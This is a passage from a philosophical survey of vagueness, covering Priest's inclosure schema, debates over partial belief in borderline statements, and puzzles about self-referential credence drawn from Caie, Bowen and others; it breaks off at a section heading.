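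MacFarlane supports this with an example of eleven apples on a table. Someone asked for "the large one" will hand over the biggest, and someone asked for "the four large ones" will hand over the biggest four. Neither request is mistaken, so speakers seem free to move the boundary as needed. A defender of hidden boundaries can say, as the linguist Christopher Kennedy does, that each request creates a new context with its own sharp boundary. MacFarlane objects that the speaker and hearer would then both have to know which boundary was meant, and neither does. He compares them to someone who points vaguely at a mess of coloured pills and says "This one is red", but can't say which pill she means.

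A worker at the plant can still be ignorant of the supervisor's standard if he hasn't heard it yet, and he can ask her what it is. But if the supervisor herself hasn't decided how to classify 84 mm apples, there is no standard for that size for the worker to discover.

If Williamson is right and MacFarlane is wrong, there is a fact about where "large" begins, and the worker doesn't know it. Measuring the apple wouldn't reveal it, and neither would surveying how people talk, because nobody knows how usage determines a boundary.

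### Priest's common pattern

In *Inclosures, Vagueness, and Self-Reference*, Priest (2010) says he used to think the sorites and the liar were quite different. The sorites depends on words that seem to tolerate small changes, while the liar depends on self-reference. He now thinks both fit a pattern he calls the *inclosure schema*.

The schema involves a property and an operation. Given a collection of things that all have the property, the operation produces something that isn't in the collection (Priest calls this condition Transcendence) but does have the property (Closure). The contradiction appears when the collection contains everything with the property, because the operation must then produce something that is both outside the collection and inside it.

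| | Liar | Sorites |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Being a true sentence | Being bald, among men with 0 to 100,000 hairs |
| Operation | Write "This sentence is not in the collection" | Pick the first man who is not in the collection |
| A small collection | "Snow is white" and "Grass is green". The new sentence is true and isn't one of them. | Men with 0 to 10 hairs. The man with 11 hairs is bald and isn't one of them. |
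| The complete collection | "This sentence is not one of the true sentences" is both true and not true. | The first man who is not bald is bald. |

In the sorites column, Closure comes from the one-more-hair premise. The man with 11 hairs must be bald because the man with 10 is.

Priest adds the principle that paradoxes of the same kind should have the same kind of solution. He already believes that the liar is both true and false, so he concludes that some borderline men are both bald and not bald. He can't accept the sorites argument as sound, because then every man would be bald. He therefore reads each step as stating only that two statements about neighbouring men are either both true or both false. Suppose "Tom is bald" is both true and false, and "the next man is bald" is only false. Both statements are then false, so the step linking them is true, but it doesn't follow that the next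 man is bald.

Oms and Zardini (2021) argue in *Inclosure and Intolerance* that this solution undermines the case for the common pattern. Showing that the sorites satisfies Closure requires inferring that a man is bald from the fact that the man before him is, and Priest's solution makes that inference invalid. Priest can answer that his schema requires the conditions only to *appear* to hold. But two arguments can look alike and go wrong for different reasons, so this answer weakens the case for treating them the same way.

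Beall, in *End of inclosure*, agrees with Priest that the liar is both true and false but thinks the inclosure schema is a poor reason to say the same of the sorites. His main example is Curry's paradox, which uses a sentence of the form "If this sentence is true, then A". When A is absurd, the paradox seems to fit the schema as well as the liar does. But treating the Curry sentence as both true and false would let us prove A, so Priest can't give it the same solution.

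Priest and four colleagues replied that Curry's reasoning can also prove something true, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and that these cases don't fit the schema. Beall answered that a sorites argument can also prove something true, for example that 10,000 grains make a heap, so if true conclusions exclude Curry's paradox from the schema, they should exclude the sorites too. He added that most words are vague, whereas sentences like the liar are rare, so Priest's proposal would put true contradictions almost everywhere.

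### One treatment for two problems

McGee connects vagueness and paradox by treating "true" as a vague word. Calling "Tom is bald" true seems to amount to calling Tom bald. So if the rules of English don't settle whether Tom is bald, they don't settle whether "Tom is bald" is true either. "True" therefore already has unsettled cases, and McGee proposes to count the liar sentence as another.

Oms Sardans, in *On Common Solutions to the Liar and the Sorites*, objects that McGee has found a common way to prevent the paradoxes but not a common cause. On McGee's own account, the rules for "bald" give no answer about Tom, whereas the rules for "true" give conflicting answers about the liar. McGee proposes reforming "true" to remove the conflict. Oms Sardans grants that vague words can produce conflicts too. Someone who considers the men in order, starting with the hairless one, may feel forced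 to call Tom bald, while someone who starts at the other end may feel forced to call him not bald.

Field also treats both problems the same way, but for different reasons. He restricts the law of excluded middle, so he doesn't have to accept "The liar is true or not true" or "Tom is bald or not bald". With the liar, this lets him keep the truth schema without contradiction. There is no threat of contradiction in Tom's case, but there seems to be no fact about whether Tom is bald, and Field finds it hard to maintain this while insisting that Tom either is or isn't. The convenience of using one logic for both problems doesn't show that the liar is vague or that baldness is paradoxical.

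Eklund (2000), in *Paradoxes and the Foundations of Semantics and Metaphysics*, argues that both paradoxes come from claims that are part of what the words mean but together lead to absurdity. He says the same of a puzzle about personal identity in which one person divides into two. This common cause is broad enough that the cases it covers could still differ greatly.

Stipulation also affects vague terms and the liar sentence differently. If everyone agrees to use "bald" for men with fewer than 10,000 hairs, the premise that one more hair never stops a bald man from being bald is false at 9,999 hairs, and the first man outside the collection of bald men is not bald. An agreement about whether the liar sentence counts as true works only if people also give up the truth schema for that sentence.

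The liar and Tom's case also differ in what follows from an answer. Calling Tom bald leads to a contradiction only when combined with the one-more-hair premise and the fact that some other man clearly isn't bald. But either answer about the liar leads to the opposite answer through the truth schema alone.

### What to do while the theories disagree

Epistemicists, Dorr, MacFarlane, Priest, McGee and Field can all agree that people could find out whether Tom has fewer than 7,000 hairs by counting them, and might still be unable to say whether he is bald. They can also agree that a clinic can set a boundary for "bald" and apply it by counting. An epistemicist would say the clinic had given the word a new meaning, while MacFarlane would say it had made a decision, but the clinic would do the same thing either way. None of them can resolve the liar paradox by counting or by setting such a boundary.

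Epistemicists, MacFarlane and Priest disagree about whether someone could be mistaken in calling Tom, a borderline case, bald. An epistemicist would say that she might have the facts wrong, although nobody could ever show it. MacFarlane would say that she has missed no fact but may confuse colleagues who draw the line elsewhere. Priest could say that she is right and that someone who calls Tom not bald is also right.

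Asked whether Tom is bald, an epistemicist would consider "I don't know" accurate, but Dorr would consider it misleading from someone who can see Tom's scalp clearly. "He's a borderline case" is a safer reply, because both can accept it and it doesn't suggest that another look at Tom would help.

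## How strongly to believe a borderline statement

Someone who knows that Tom is a borderline case of baldness may still lean towards calling him bald. An obvious credence for her to give that statement is 0.5, the same as for heads before a fair coin toss, though half-believing a borderline statement seems to differ from half-expecting heads. The difference appears when she combines two such beliefs.

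### The conjunction test

Suppose someone is about to flip two fair coins, A and B. An onlooker should have a credence of 0.5 that A will land heads and 0.5 that B will land tails. Neither coin affects the other, so her credence that both will happen should be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Now suppose she examines the coins in good light. A is a borderline case of "shiny" and B is a borderline case of "old". She half-believes that A is shiny and half-believes that B is old. MacFarlane, in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, points out that it doesn't seem irrational for her to half-believe "A is shiny and B is old" too.

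Wright discusses a version with Tom, who now gains a little fat with every hair he loses, until he is a borderline case of both "fat" and "bald". The onlooker can't weigh him or count his hairs. Suppose she thinks she has a 0.6 chance of being right that he weighs more than 220 pounds, and a 0.6 chance of being right that he has fewer than 7,000 hairs. If the two claims are independent, her chance of being right about both is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. She should therefore lean towards each claim separately but against the two together. "Tom is fat and bald" doesn't seem to work this way. If she hesitantly accepts that he is fat and hesitantly accepts that he is bald, she can accept both together with no more hesitation. (Independence is a doubtful assumption if she knows that he gains fat whenever he loses hair, but the coins don't have this problem.)

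The gap widens as the list of statements grows. If ten independent claims each have a credence of 0.5, their joint credence is about 0.001. Yet MacFarlane finds it reasonable to believe that a man who is borderline in each respect is bald, thin and nice about as strongly as that he is bald.

The test relies on an onlooker's sense of what would be irrational, which is not always reliable. People sometimes rate "A and B" as more likely than A alone, even when both are matters of fact. But here the onlooker can easily see why the risk of error builds up when claims about weight and hair count are combined, while it is hard to say what risk would build up for "fat" and "bald".

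### Schiffer's second kind of partial belief

Schiffer concludes in *The things we mean* (2003) that there are two kinds of partial belief. *Standard* partial belief is ordinary credence, which should obey the rules of probability. *Vagueness-related* partial belief is a separate attitude that those rules don't govern.

One of Schiffer's examples of the standard kind is someone who is fairly sure she left her glasses in her office. She knows she could find out by going to look, and she could be in this state even if every word in her language were precise. Someone already looking at Tom in good light can't find out whether he is bald by looking anywhere else. MacFarlane describes this second person's attitude as ambivalence, because she feels pulled towards both "bald" and "not bald" without thinking that either is determinately right.

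Schiffer first proposed that belief in statements someone is sure are borderline follows the Łukasiewicz rules, which degree theorists use for truth. Under these rules, a person believes "A and B" only as strongly as whichever of the two they believe less. Two half-beliefs therefore combine into a half-belief, as the example of the shiny, old coin seems to require.

Wright thinks this would be a serious problem for epistemicism, the view that "bald" has a sharp boundary nobody can know. On that view, whether Tom is fat and whether he is bald are hidden facts, just like his weight and his hair count, so the onlooker's beliefs about all four should be of the same kind and multiply in the same way. If she is right not to multiply her beliefs about "fat" and "bald", epistemicism seems to be wrong. An epistemicist can answer that she is making a mistake, because she doesn't realise there is a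 boundary to be wrong about. That would explain her attitude but not justify it, so the epistemicist has to say nearly everyone is too confident about conjunctions of borderline statements.

Schiffer goes further and uses the attitude to explain what vagueness is. Roughly, Tom is a borderline case of "bald" if someone in ideal conditions for judging could have a vagueness-related partial belief that he is. Wright objects that such a belief might have an irrelevant cause, such as a neurological disorder that gives someone a vagueness-related partial belief that it will snow tomorrow. Schiffer guards against this by requiring that the person's concept of baldness produce the belief. But Wright argues that something about the concept then explains the belief, so the belief is an effect of vagueness and can't be what vagueness consists in.

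Wright also doubts that the attitude is special to vagueness. He invents the word "schmall", which applies to people under 5′6″ and doesn't apply to people over 6′. The definition doesn't cover anyone in between. "Schmall" is incomplete rather than vague, since its gap has exact edges. But if someone half-believes that a man of 5′10″ is schmall, and half-believes another statement about him that uses an incompletely defined word, she seems free to half-believe their conjunction. The conjunction test may therefore separate ignorance from unsettled language without showing which kind of unsettled language is involved.

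### Where the rules go wrong

MacFarlane finds the idea of two kinds of partial belief compelling but thinks Schiffer's rules for them fail. One of his objections applies Edgington's problem for degrees of truth to belief, using an example adapted from the philosopher Rosanna Keefe. Tek is taller than Tim, and both are borderline cases of "tall". Suppose someone believes "Tek is tall" to degree 0.5 and "Tim is tall" to degree 0.4. By Schiffer's rules, she should believe "Tek is not tall" to degree 0.5, and "Tim is tall and Tek is not" to the lower of 0.4 and 0.5, which is 0.4. The rules also give 0.4 for "Tim and Tek are both tall". But she ought to reject "Tim is tall and Tek is not" outright, since Tek is taller.

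The other objection concerns cases that mix vagueness with ignorance. Schiffer's basic law is that four numbers must add up to 1: the standard belief that a statement is true, the standard belief that it is false, and the two vagueness-related beliefs. MacFarlane's example is John, who doesn't know how many hairs Frank has:

| Frank's hairs | John's credence in this number | How strongly John would believe "Frank is bald" if he knew it |
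|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | Completely |
| 18 | 0.3 | 0.8, because of vagueness |
| 37 | 0.3 | 0.5, because of vagueness |
| 5,000 | 0.2 | Not at all |

John's vagueness-related belief that Frank is bald is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.39. His standard belief that Frank is bald is 0.2, from the case with no hairs. John is similarly unsure of Mary's height, and so of whether she is tall. Schiffer's rules multiply standard beliefs but take the lower or higher of two vagueness-related ones, with these results:

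| John's attitude | Frank is bald | Mary is tall | Frank is bald and Mary is tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard belief that it is true | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |
| Standard belief that it is false | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.06 = 0.44 |
| Vagueness-related belief that it is true | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.26 (the lower) |
| Vagueness-related belief that it is false | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.21 (the higher) |
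| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |

The last total breaks the basic law. MacFarlane reports in *Reply to Schiffer* that Schiffer accepted the counterexample and proposed a new rule that makes vagueness-related belief in "A and B" the average of the beliefs in A and in B. This brings the total for Frank and Mary to 1. But if John thinks it less likely that Frank has no hairs (0.1) and more likely that he has 5,000 (0.3), the total becomes 1.04. The new rule also has the strange consequence that someone who believes A to degree 0.8 and B to degree 0.2 should believe "A and B" to degree 0.5, much more strongly than she believes B.

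MacFarlane attributes the problem to the basic law, which requires the two kinds of belief to stay coordinated. But Schiffer calculates them so differently that there is no reason to expect they will.

### Believing neither side

Field rejects the idea of two kinds of partial belief. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (2000), he proposes one kind, which follows the ordinary probability rules whenever vagueness isn't in question. He still accepted the law of excluded middle when he wrote the paper, but he has since restricted it.

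Suppose someone has never seen Tom. She thinks there is a 0.2 chance that he is definitely bald, a 0.3 chance that he is definitely not bald and a 0.5 chance that he is a borderline case. On Field's view, her degree of belief that he is bald should be 0.2, the chance that he is *definitely* bald, and her degree of belief that he isn't bald should be 0.3. These add up to only 0.5, and the missing 0.5 is the degree to which she regards the question as having no determinate answer. If she meets Tom and becomes sure that he is a borderline case, both degrees of belief should fall to 0. Her degree of belief that he is either bald or not bald stays at 1 throughout.

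On Field's account, a reasoner should believe "heads" and "not heads" to degree 0.5 each before a fair coin toss, but should believe "Tom is bald" and "Tom is not bald" to degree 0 each if Tom is definitely a borderline case. Field uses this difference to explain why it is misguided to wonder whether Tom is *really* bald. Someone thinks there is something to find out when her degrees of belief in the two answers add up to 1, but not when both are 0.

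Field applies the same idea to the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets. A mathematician whose degrees of belief in the hypothesis and its negation add up to 1 may look for evidence about which is true. One who thinks the concept of a set is indeterminate will have degrees of belief that add up to less than 1. She will consider it a mistake to look for such evidence, and may think it worth developing both set theory with the hypothesis and set theory with its negation. The two mathematicians can use the same logic and prove the same theorems, and still choose different research projects.

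A drawback of Field's proposal is that it rules out partial belief in a statement known to be borderline. Under it, someone who is sure that Tek and Tim are both borderline cases should believe "Tek is tall" and "Tim is tall" to the same degree, 0, even though Tek is taller. Field also has to reject the starting point of the conjunction test, that someone should half-believe "A is shiny". His defender could reply that what feels like a half-belief is only a willingness to use the word.

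### Expected degrees of truth

Nicholas Smith, the degree theorist, also wants a single kind of belief but allows it to take middling values in borderline cases. He identifies someone's degree of belief in a statement with the statement's *expected* degree of truth, which is its average degree of truth across the possibilities she takes seriously, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. In *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, Keefe (2016) illustrates this with a man called Don, whose height could be either of two borderline values.

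Suppose Don is either 178 cm tall, which makes "Don is tall" 0.4 true, or 182 cm tall, which makes it 0.8 true. Someone who thinks the two heights equally likely should believe that Don is tall to degree 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. If she thinks there is a 0.8 chance that he is 178 cm, her degree of belief should be 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48. If she knows his height, it should equal the statement's degree of truth. When vagueness isn't involved, every degree of truth is 0 or 1, so this weighted average is an ordinary probability.

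This method also avoids John's missing 0.03. It finds the degree of truth of "Frank is bald and Mary is tall" for every combination of hair count and height, then averages the results. If John's vagueness-related beliefs match the degrees of truth, the average is about 0.37 for the conjunction and 0.63 for its denial, which add up to 1.

Keefe's main objection is that Smith's formula mixes a person's own estimates of likelihood with degrees of truth that don't depend on that person. Suppose Bob and Cam both know Tek's exact height, but Bob is more generous with the word "tall". We would naturally say that Bob believes "Tek is tall" more strongly than Cam does. But the formula gives them the same degree of belief, equal to the statement's actual degree of truth. A defender could say that the formula describes how strongly they *should* believe it. Keefe considers this idealisation, but doubts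 that the resulting number could guide anyone's actions.

To choose an action, someone needs to know how much of her degree of belief comes from ignorance and how much from vagueness. Suppose she believes to degree 0.6 that Don is tall. If that is because there is a 60% chance that he is clearly tall and a 40% chance that he is clearly short, she could sensibly bet on it at the right odds. If she knows his height and believes it to degree 0.6 because the statement is 0.6 true, Smith says that she shouldn't bet at all, because nobody could ever decide who had won.

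Smith wants a single number for strength of belief because a person acts in only one way at a time. Someone who is unsure whether a dog is dangerous, because of both ignorance and vagueness, can't back away slowly and run off screaming at once. Keefe replies that a single action doesn't show a single strength of belief behind it. Someone who wants coffee may not reach at all for a drink halfway between coffee and tea, and may not become steadily keener as the drink gets closer to coffee. Keefe doubts that there is one right attitude to borderline statements. People who recognise that a man is a borderline case of "tall" may be unsure whether he is tall, partly believe it, not believe it, or just call him "tallish". She thinks they only sometimes believe it to a fairly exact degree.

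Another proposal, which Williams (2010) considers in *Degree supervaluational logic*, is that someone's credence in a borderline statement should match the share of precisifications on which it is true, with 0.5 for the most central cases. "Tim is tall and Tek is not" then gets 0, as it should. But if the boundaries for "shiny" and "old" vary independently, "A is shiny and B is old" gets only 0.25.

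The table below compares the answers when everyone knows the relevant facts. In it, "A is shiny", "B is old" and "Tek is tall" are halfway cases, and "Tim is tall" would get 0.4 on every approach except Field's.

| Approach | A is shiny | A is shiny and B is old | Tim is tall and Tek is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary credence about a hidden boundary | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Schiffer's original rules | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
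| Field | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smith | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Share of precisifications | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The most natural answers seem to be 0.5, 0.5 and 0, but no approach gives all three. The probability rules split a belief of 0.5 in "A is shiny" between "A is shiny and B is old" and "A is shiny and B is not old". If the first gets the whole 0.5, the second gets 0, although it seems just as believable. The Łukasiewicz rules avoid this, but they give the wrong answer for Tim and Tek because they ignore how statements depend on each other. A better theory might treat related and unrelated statements differently. MacFarlane complains that Schiffer doesn't say how to do this, or even what would make two vague statements independent.

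### A proof that pushes towards Field's answer

In *Indeterminacy and Triviality*, Santorio and Williams (2022) present a puzzle for everyone who allows middling belief in a statement known to be borderline. It starts from the principle, which they call *Certainty*, that anyone who is certain of a statement should also be certain that it is determinately true. They motivate this principle with bets, since it would be strange to be willing to bet at any odds that Frida is tall while doubting that she is determinately tall.

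With a few standard assumptions, the principle leads to a surprising result. Here is the argument applied to Tom:

1. Suppose an onlooker were to learn for certain that Tom is bald. Her credence that he is bald would be 1.
2. Her credence that he is determinately bald would then also be 1. (Certainty)
3. So her present credence that he is determinately bald, *given* that he is bald, is 1. (From 2)
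4. If B is certain given A, her credence in B can't be lower than her credence in A. So she must be at least as confident that Tom is determinately bald as that he is bald.
5. Now suppose she is certain that Tom is a borderline case. Her credence that he is determinately bald is 0, so her credence that he is bald must be 0 too. (From 4)

The same reasoning applies to "Tom is not bald", so she should reject both. Field gives this answer, at least when he represents a belief by a single number. He sometimes uses the whole range from 0 to 1 instead, which many people would read as having no opinion. Santorio and Williams read even that version as rejection, but acknowledge that the interpretation is delicate.

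They don't think the proof vindicates Field, because rejection is much less plausible for other kinds of indeterminacy. Some philosophers hold that nothing yet determines whether a traveller will catch her train this afternoon. If they are right, she would have to reject "I will catch the train" completely, and she could hardly plan her day. So we may have to give up one of the other assumptions.

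Giving up Certainty is not enough to avoid the problem, though it looks like the easiest way out. Someone walking along a row of roses that change gradually from red to orange might be certain that one rose is red but have a slight doubt that it is *determinately* red. Santorio and Williams show that a weaker principle, which requires her only to be *nearly* certain that it is determinately red, still leads to credences near 0 in borderline cases. Smith can't give up Certainty anyway, because his account implies it. An expected degree of truth can reach 1 only if the statement is completely true in every possibility that the person takes seriously.

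Line 1 of the proof also assumes that someone could learn a vague statement such as "Tom is bald". Perhaps people can only learn determinate things. On this view, if the barber tells a caller that Tom is bald, the caller strictly learns only something like the fact that the barber said so. This might save middling credences, but it is a controversial claim about evidence. The philosopher Andrew Bacon argues that much of what people learn from perception and from each other is vague. Another option is to change how credences respond to vague information, so that line 4 fails. Santorio and Williams think this needs a philosophical justification that nobody has yet worked out.

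### Ngo and Wentworth on uncertainty that no data can remove

The AI researchers Richard Ngo and John Wentworth had a similar disagreement in the comments on Ngo's essay *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024). Ngo objects to reasoning entirely in credences about statements that are either true or false. He argues that "this is large" can be more or less true, and so can an approximation such as "the shop is 500 metres away".

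Wentworth replied that degrees of truth hide what is interesting about these examples. People interpret "large" in several ways, and the useful question is which one fits the context. Likewise, the error in "500 metres away" is measured in metres, not degrees of truth.

Ngo answered with a case in which the context doesn't settle the interpretation. A friend says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years. "Extinct" may or may not cover a future in which people have genetically engineered themselves into another species, uploaded their minds to computers, or frozen themselves for later revival. Ngo argued that if the friend had never considered these possibilities, there is no fact about whether the claim included them. This is very close to Peirce's account of vagueness as an indeterminacy in the speaker's habits.

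Wentworth accepted the example but thought credences could handle it. A Bayesian reasoner (one that assigns credences and updates them by Bayes' rule) can treat the meaning of the friend's sentence as an unknown quantity, with the sentence, the conversation and the friend's later explanations as evidence. The mathematics allows the uncertainty to remain even if the reasoner learns the complete physical state of the friend's brain and of the world. Wentworth compared this to a simple model of a gas, in which the temperature determines how widely the particles' velocities vary. A reasoner who knows every particle's velocity can estimate the temperature very closely, but some uncertainty remains even though the model contains nothing else to learn. A commenter asked what would resolve the remaining uncertainty about meaning and was told that nothing would.

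This differs from epistemicism because Wentworth doesn't claim that the word has a hidden boundary. He points out that a quantity in a reasoner's model need not correspond to anything in the world. But then it is unclear what the remaining credence is about. If no outcome could count as the right one, nobody could test whether such credences are well calibrated. The conjunction test would also still apply to them. If the reasoner treats the meanings of "shiny" and "old" as independent unknowns, its two credences of 0.5 will multiply to 0.25.

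Ngo later raised a different objection, using an example from the essay. It is roughly true that the Earth is a sphere, and true by definition that every point on a sphere's surface is the same distance from its centre. Together these statements imply that the Earth has no mountains. A reasoner with a credence of 0.85 in the first statement and 1 in the second must have a credence of at least 0.85 in this conclusion, which seems plainly false.

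Wentworth could reply that "sphere" has a loose meaning in the first statement and an exact one in the second, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The example also poses a problem for the usual degrees of truth. Under the Łukasiewicz rules, if "the Earth is a sphere" is 0.85 true and "if it is a sphere, its surface points are equally far from its centre" is completely true, then the conclusion is at least 0.85 true. Ngo doesn't defend those rules and instead recommends judging whole models, so someone can call the spherical model of the Earth useful for astronomy but terrible for choosing where to ski.

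If Wentworth is right, a reasoner could have a credence of 0.5 both that Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs when he died and that Tom is bald. The two credences would differ only in how information changes them. Complete knowledge of the physical world, past and present, would move the first to 0 or 1 but could leave the second at 0.5. A reasoner that could predict this about its own credences would know, before anyone recounted Tom's hairs, that the recount wouldn't help it decide whether he is bald.

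## Beliefs about statements that mention those very beliefs

A reasoner that knows its own credences can avoid a pointless recount of Tom's hairs, but this knowledge causes trouble when a statement is about the reasoner's own answers or credences.

Suppose someone must reply "yes" or "no" to the question "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" If she replies "yes", she hasn't answered "no", so the correct answer was "no". If she replies "no", she has answered "no", so the correct answer was "yes". No evidence would help her, not even a complete scan of her own brain. But a friend who can predict her reply could write down the correct answer beforehand, and everyone in the room knows it once she has spoken. So the question, unlike the liar sentence, has a consistent answer whatever she replies, although she is the one person who can't give it.

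Caie describes a similar case about knowledge, which involves the sentence "Alpha doesn't know that this sentence is true", where Alpha is a perfectly logical reasoner. If Alpha knew the sentence was true, it would be true, so Alpha wouldn't know it. Therefore Alpha doesn't know it, which makes the sentence true. Alpha's exact duplicate, Omega, can learn from this proof that the sentence is true. Alpha can follow the same proof, but if classical logic holds, Alpha can't come to know its conclusion. Since the two have the same evidence, Alpha's ignorance doesn't come from a lack of evidence.

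### A credence with no stable value

Let S be the sentence "This system's credence in S is below 0.5", and suppose the system is a program that can read its own credences exactly.

1. Suppose the program's credence in S is 0.3.
2. Then S is true. The program can see this, so it should raise its credence in S to 1.
3. Now its credence isn't below 0.5, so S is false. The program can see this too, so it should lower its credence to 0.
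4. Now S is true again, as in line 2.

Any credence below 0.5 leads to line 2, and any credence of 0.5 or higher leads to line 3. The program could foresee this loop before adopting a credence, but that wouldn't help it choose one.

S may look like a trick of wording, but the same problem can come up without any odd sentences. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, discusses three cases based on examples from the philosopher Hilary Greaves:

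| Situation | Effect of the person's credence | Credences that match the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| James must leap across a chasm, and confidence helps | His chance of making it equals his credence that he will | Any |
| Alice wants a promotion, and her insecure boss prefers people who lack confidence | Her chance of promotion is 1 minus her credence that she will get it | Only 0.5 |
| Alice's boss adopts a strict rule | She gets the promotion if her credence is below 0.5, and not otherwise | None |

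James's case resembles the truth-teller, since more than one credence fits and there is no reason to prefer any of them. Under the strict rule, Alice is in the same position as the program with S. In the middle case, her credence also affects the outcome, but 0.5 is a good answer because it is her real chance of promotion.

The program's difficulty with S is a conflict between its credence in S and what it knows about that credence. The program isn't ignorant, because it already knows the only fact that matters, its own credence. S isn't vague, because "below 0.5" has an exact boundary. S also isn't a liar sentence, as Caie points out in work discussed by Mahtani (2014) in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism' (Guest post by Anna Mahtani)*. If the program's credence is 0.3, S is true and no contradiction follows. An engineer who reads 0.3 in the program's memory can be certain of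 S.

Mahtani compares such sentences to what the philosopher Roy Sorensen calls blindspots. For example, "Tom is bald and Annie doesn't believe that he is" could easily be true, and anyone except Annie could correctly believe it.

### Calibration is impossible

Suppose the program considers 100 sentences like S, each about its credence in that same sentence, and gives them all the same credence. All 100 are true if that credence is 0.4, and none are if it is 0.5 or 0.6. Any credence the program chooses will be at least 0.5 away from the share of sentences that are true. Its best Brier score is therefore 0.25, which it gets by choosing exactly 0.5.

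The philosopher Bas van Fraassen held that a reasoner is irrational if it can work out in advance that its credences couldn't be calibrated, even over a larger collection of similar claims. He derived the probability rules from this requirement. Caie objects that the requirement would make a reasoner irrational for having *any* credence in a sentence like S.

Mahtani suggests asking only whether anyone could have those credences and be calibrated. A stranger with a credence of 0.25 in each of 100 such sentences about Annie would be calibrated if 25 of them were true. Caie replied that calibration seems important only if reasoners should aim for it. In that case, Annie should care how calibrated the credences would be if *she* had them.

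### Caie's case for breaking the probability rules

In a 2013 paper, Caie argued that a rational reasoner may sometimes have credences that break the probability rules. Bowen sets out the argument, which uses a statement S about the reasoner's own credence in S. The reasoner needs only modest self-knowledge. If her credence in S is below 0.5, she must be more than 50% confident that it is, and if it is not below 0.5, she must be more than 50% confident that it isn't.

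1. Suppose her credence in S is below 0.5.
2. Then she is more than 50% confident that her credence in S is below 0.5. (Self-knowledge)
3. But that is exactly what S states, so her credence in S is above 0.5, which contradicts line 1.
4. So her credence in S is at least 0.5. (From 1 to 3)
5. Then she is more than 50% confident that her credence in S isn't below 0.5, and so that S is false. (Self-knowledge)
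6. Her credences in "S is true" and "S is false" therefore add up to more than 1.

Either self-knowledge or the probability rules must give way. Caie finds it implausible that rationality could *require* someone to be bad at knowing her own mind, so he gives up the rules. He also argues that breaking them can make her more accurate:

| Credence in "S is true" | Credence in "S is false" | Is S true? | Total squared error |
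|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | No | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |

The last row has the lowest possible error, although its credences add up to 1.5. In his reply to Mahtani, Caie adds that betting arguments for the probability rules fail in the same way. Suppose the reasoner will buy or sell tickets that pay $100 if a statement is true, at prices that match her credences, and a bookmaker knows her credences. If her credence in S is 0.5, he can sell her a ticket on S for $50, which will pay nothing. If her credence in "S is false" is also 0.5, he can buy a ticket on that from her for $50 and collect $100, so she loses $100 in total. If her credence in "S is false" is 1 instead, the second ticket costs $100 and pays $100, so she loses only the $50 from the first.

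An example from Greaves casts doubt on the appeal to accuracy. Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten other children can read her mind, and how likely they are to come out depends on her credence that the first child is there. If her credence is 1, each has a 50% chance of coming out. If it is 0, they all come out. If Emily believes her eyes, her best credence for each of the other ten is 0.5, which gives a total squared error of 2.5. If she convinced herself that no child is in front of her, she would be completely wrong about one child and completely right about ten, for a total of 1. But it hardly seems rational for her to deny what she can see.

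Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein respond that we should judge a belief by how well it fits the world, not by whether it changes the world into something easier to predict. On this view, the last row of the table is not a model for a rational reasoner, since its credence of 0.5 in S has a low error partly because it makes S false. The recommendation is also odd because someone who followed it would be certain that S is false and still half-believe S.

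### Less self-knowledge or less precise credences

The program can find a stable credence in S if it knows its credences only roughly. Caie works through an example in which a reasoner knows its credence to within 0.05 and treats every value in that range as equally likely. Such a program with a credence of 0.5 in S would think that its credence lies between 0.45 and 0.55. Half of that range is below 0.5, so it should give a credence of 0.5 to "my credence in S is below 0.5", which is the credence it already has in S.

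In Caie's example, the sentence is true if the reasoner's credence in it is not above 0.9, and the stable value is 9.5/11, or about 0.86. Many other kinds of imperfect self-knowledge would also work. As the reasoner's actual credence rises from 0 to 1, its confidence that it has passed the threshold only has to rise from 0 to 1 without a jump. At some point, its credence in the sentence must then equal its confidence that it has not passed the threshold.

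Caie still finds this reply unsatisfying. It works only if exact self-knowledge is either impossible or irrational, and he can't see why it would be. A program that stores its credences as numbers could presumably look them up. In his dissertation, he takes no side on whether the liar paradox is a reason to give up classical logic, but he argues that anyone who gives it up for the liar should also give it up here. On one version of that approach, nobody has to accept that the program's credence either is or isn't past the threshold.

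Bowen keeps classical logic for credences and recommends suspending judgement about S. She represents suspended judgement as a range of credences that begins below 0.5 and ends above it, such as 0.2 to 0.7, rather than as a credence of exactly 0.5. To see why, suppose someone suspends judgement on whether each of three coins of unknown bias will land heads, and also on whether all three will. If they had a credence of 0.5 in each and treated the coins as independent, their credence in all three landing heads would be 0.125, which isn't neutral. Caie's argument assumes that a credence is a single number, so it doesn't apply to a reasoner who has only a range.

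People usually suspend judgement because they lack evidence, but lack of evidence isn't the difficulty with S. Under Bowen's broader rule, which covers S, a reasoner should suspend judgement if every other attitude would violate a requirement of rationality.

A critic could object that a program with only a range has no credence below 0.5, so S is false, and the program can work that out. Bowen suggests that S is neither true nor false in this situation, like an ungrounded sentence. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, which extends Kripke's method from truth to probability, allows related cases where the method settles only that a sentence's probability is somewhere from 0 to 1.

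Ranges also face a revenge problem. One example is the sentence "Every number in this system's range for this sentence is below 0.5". If the range is 0.2 to 0.7, the sentence is false. A program with correct information about its range should then be certain that the sentence is false, but lowering the whole range to 0 makes the sentence true. Bowen answers that it should be indeterminate which range the reasoner has. She accepts that this leads to further revenge sentences about indeterminacy, and she gives the same answer at each new level.

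### Probabilities that a system knows almost exactly

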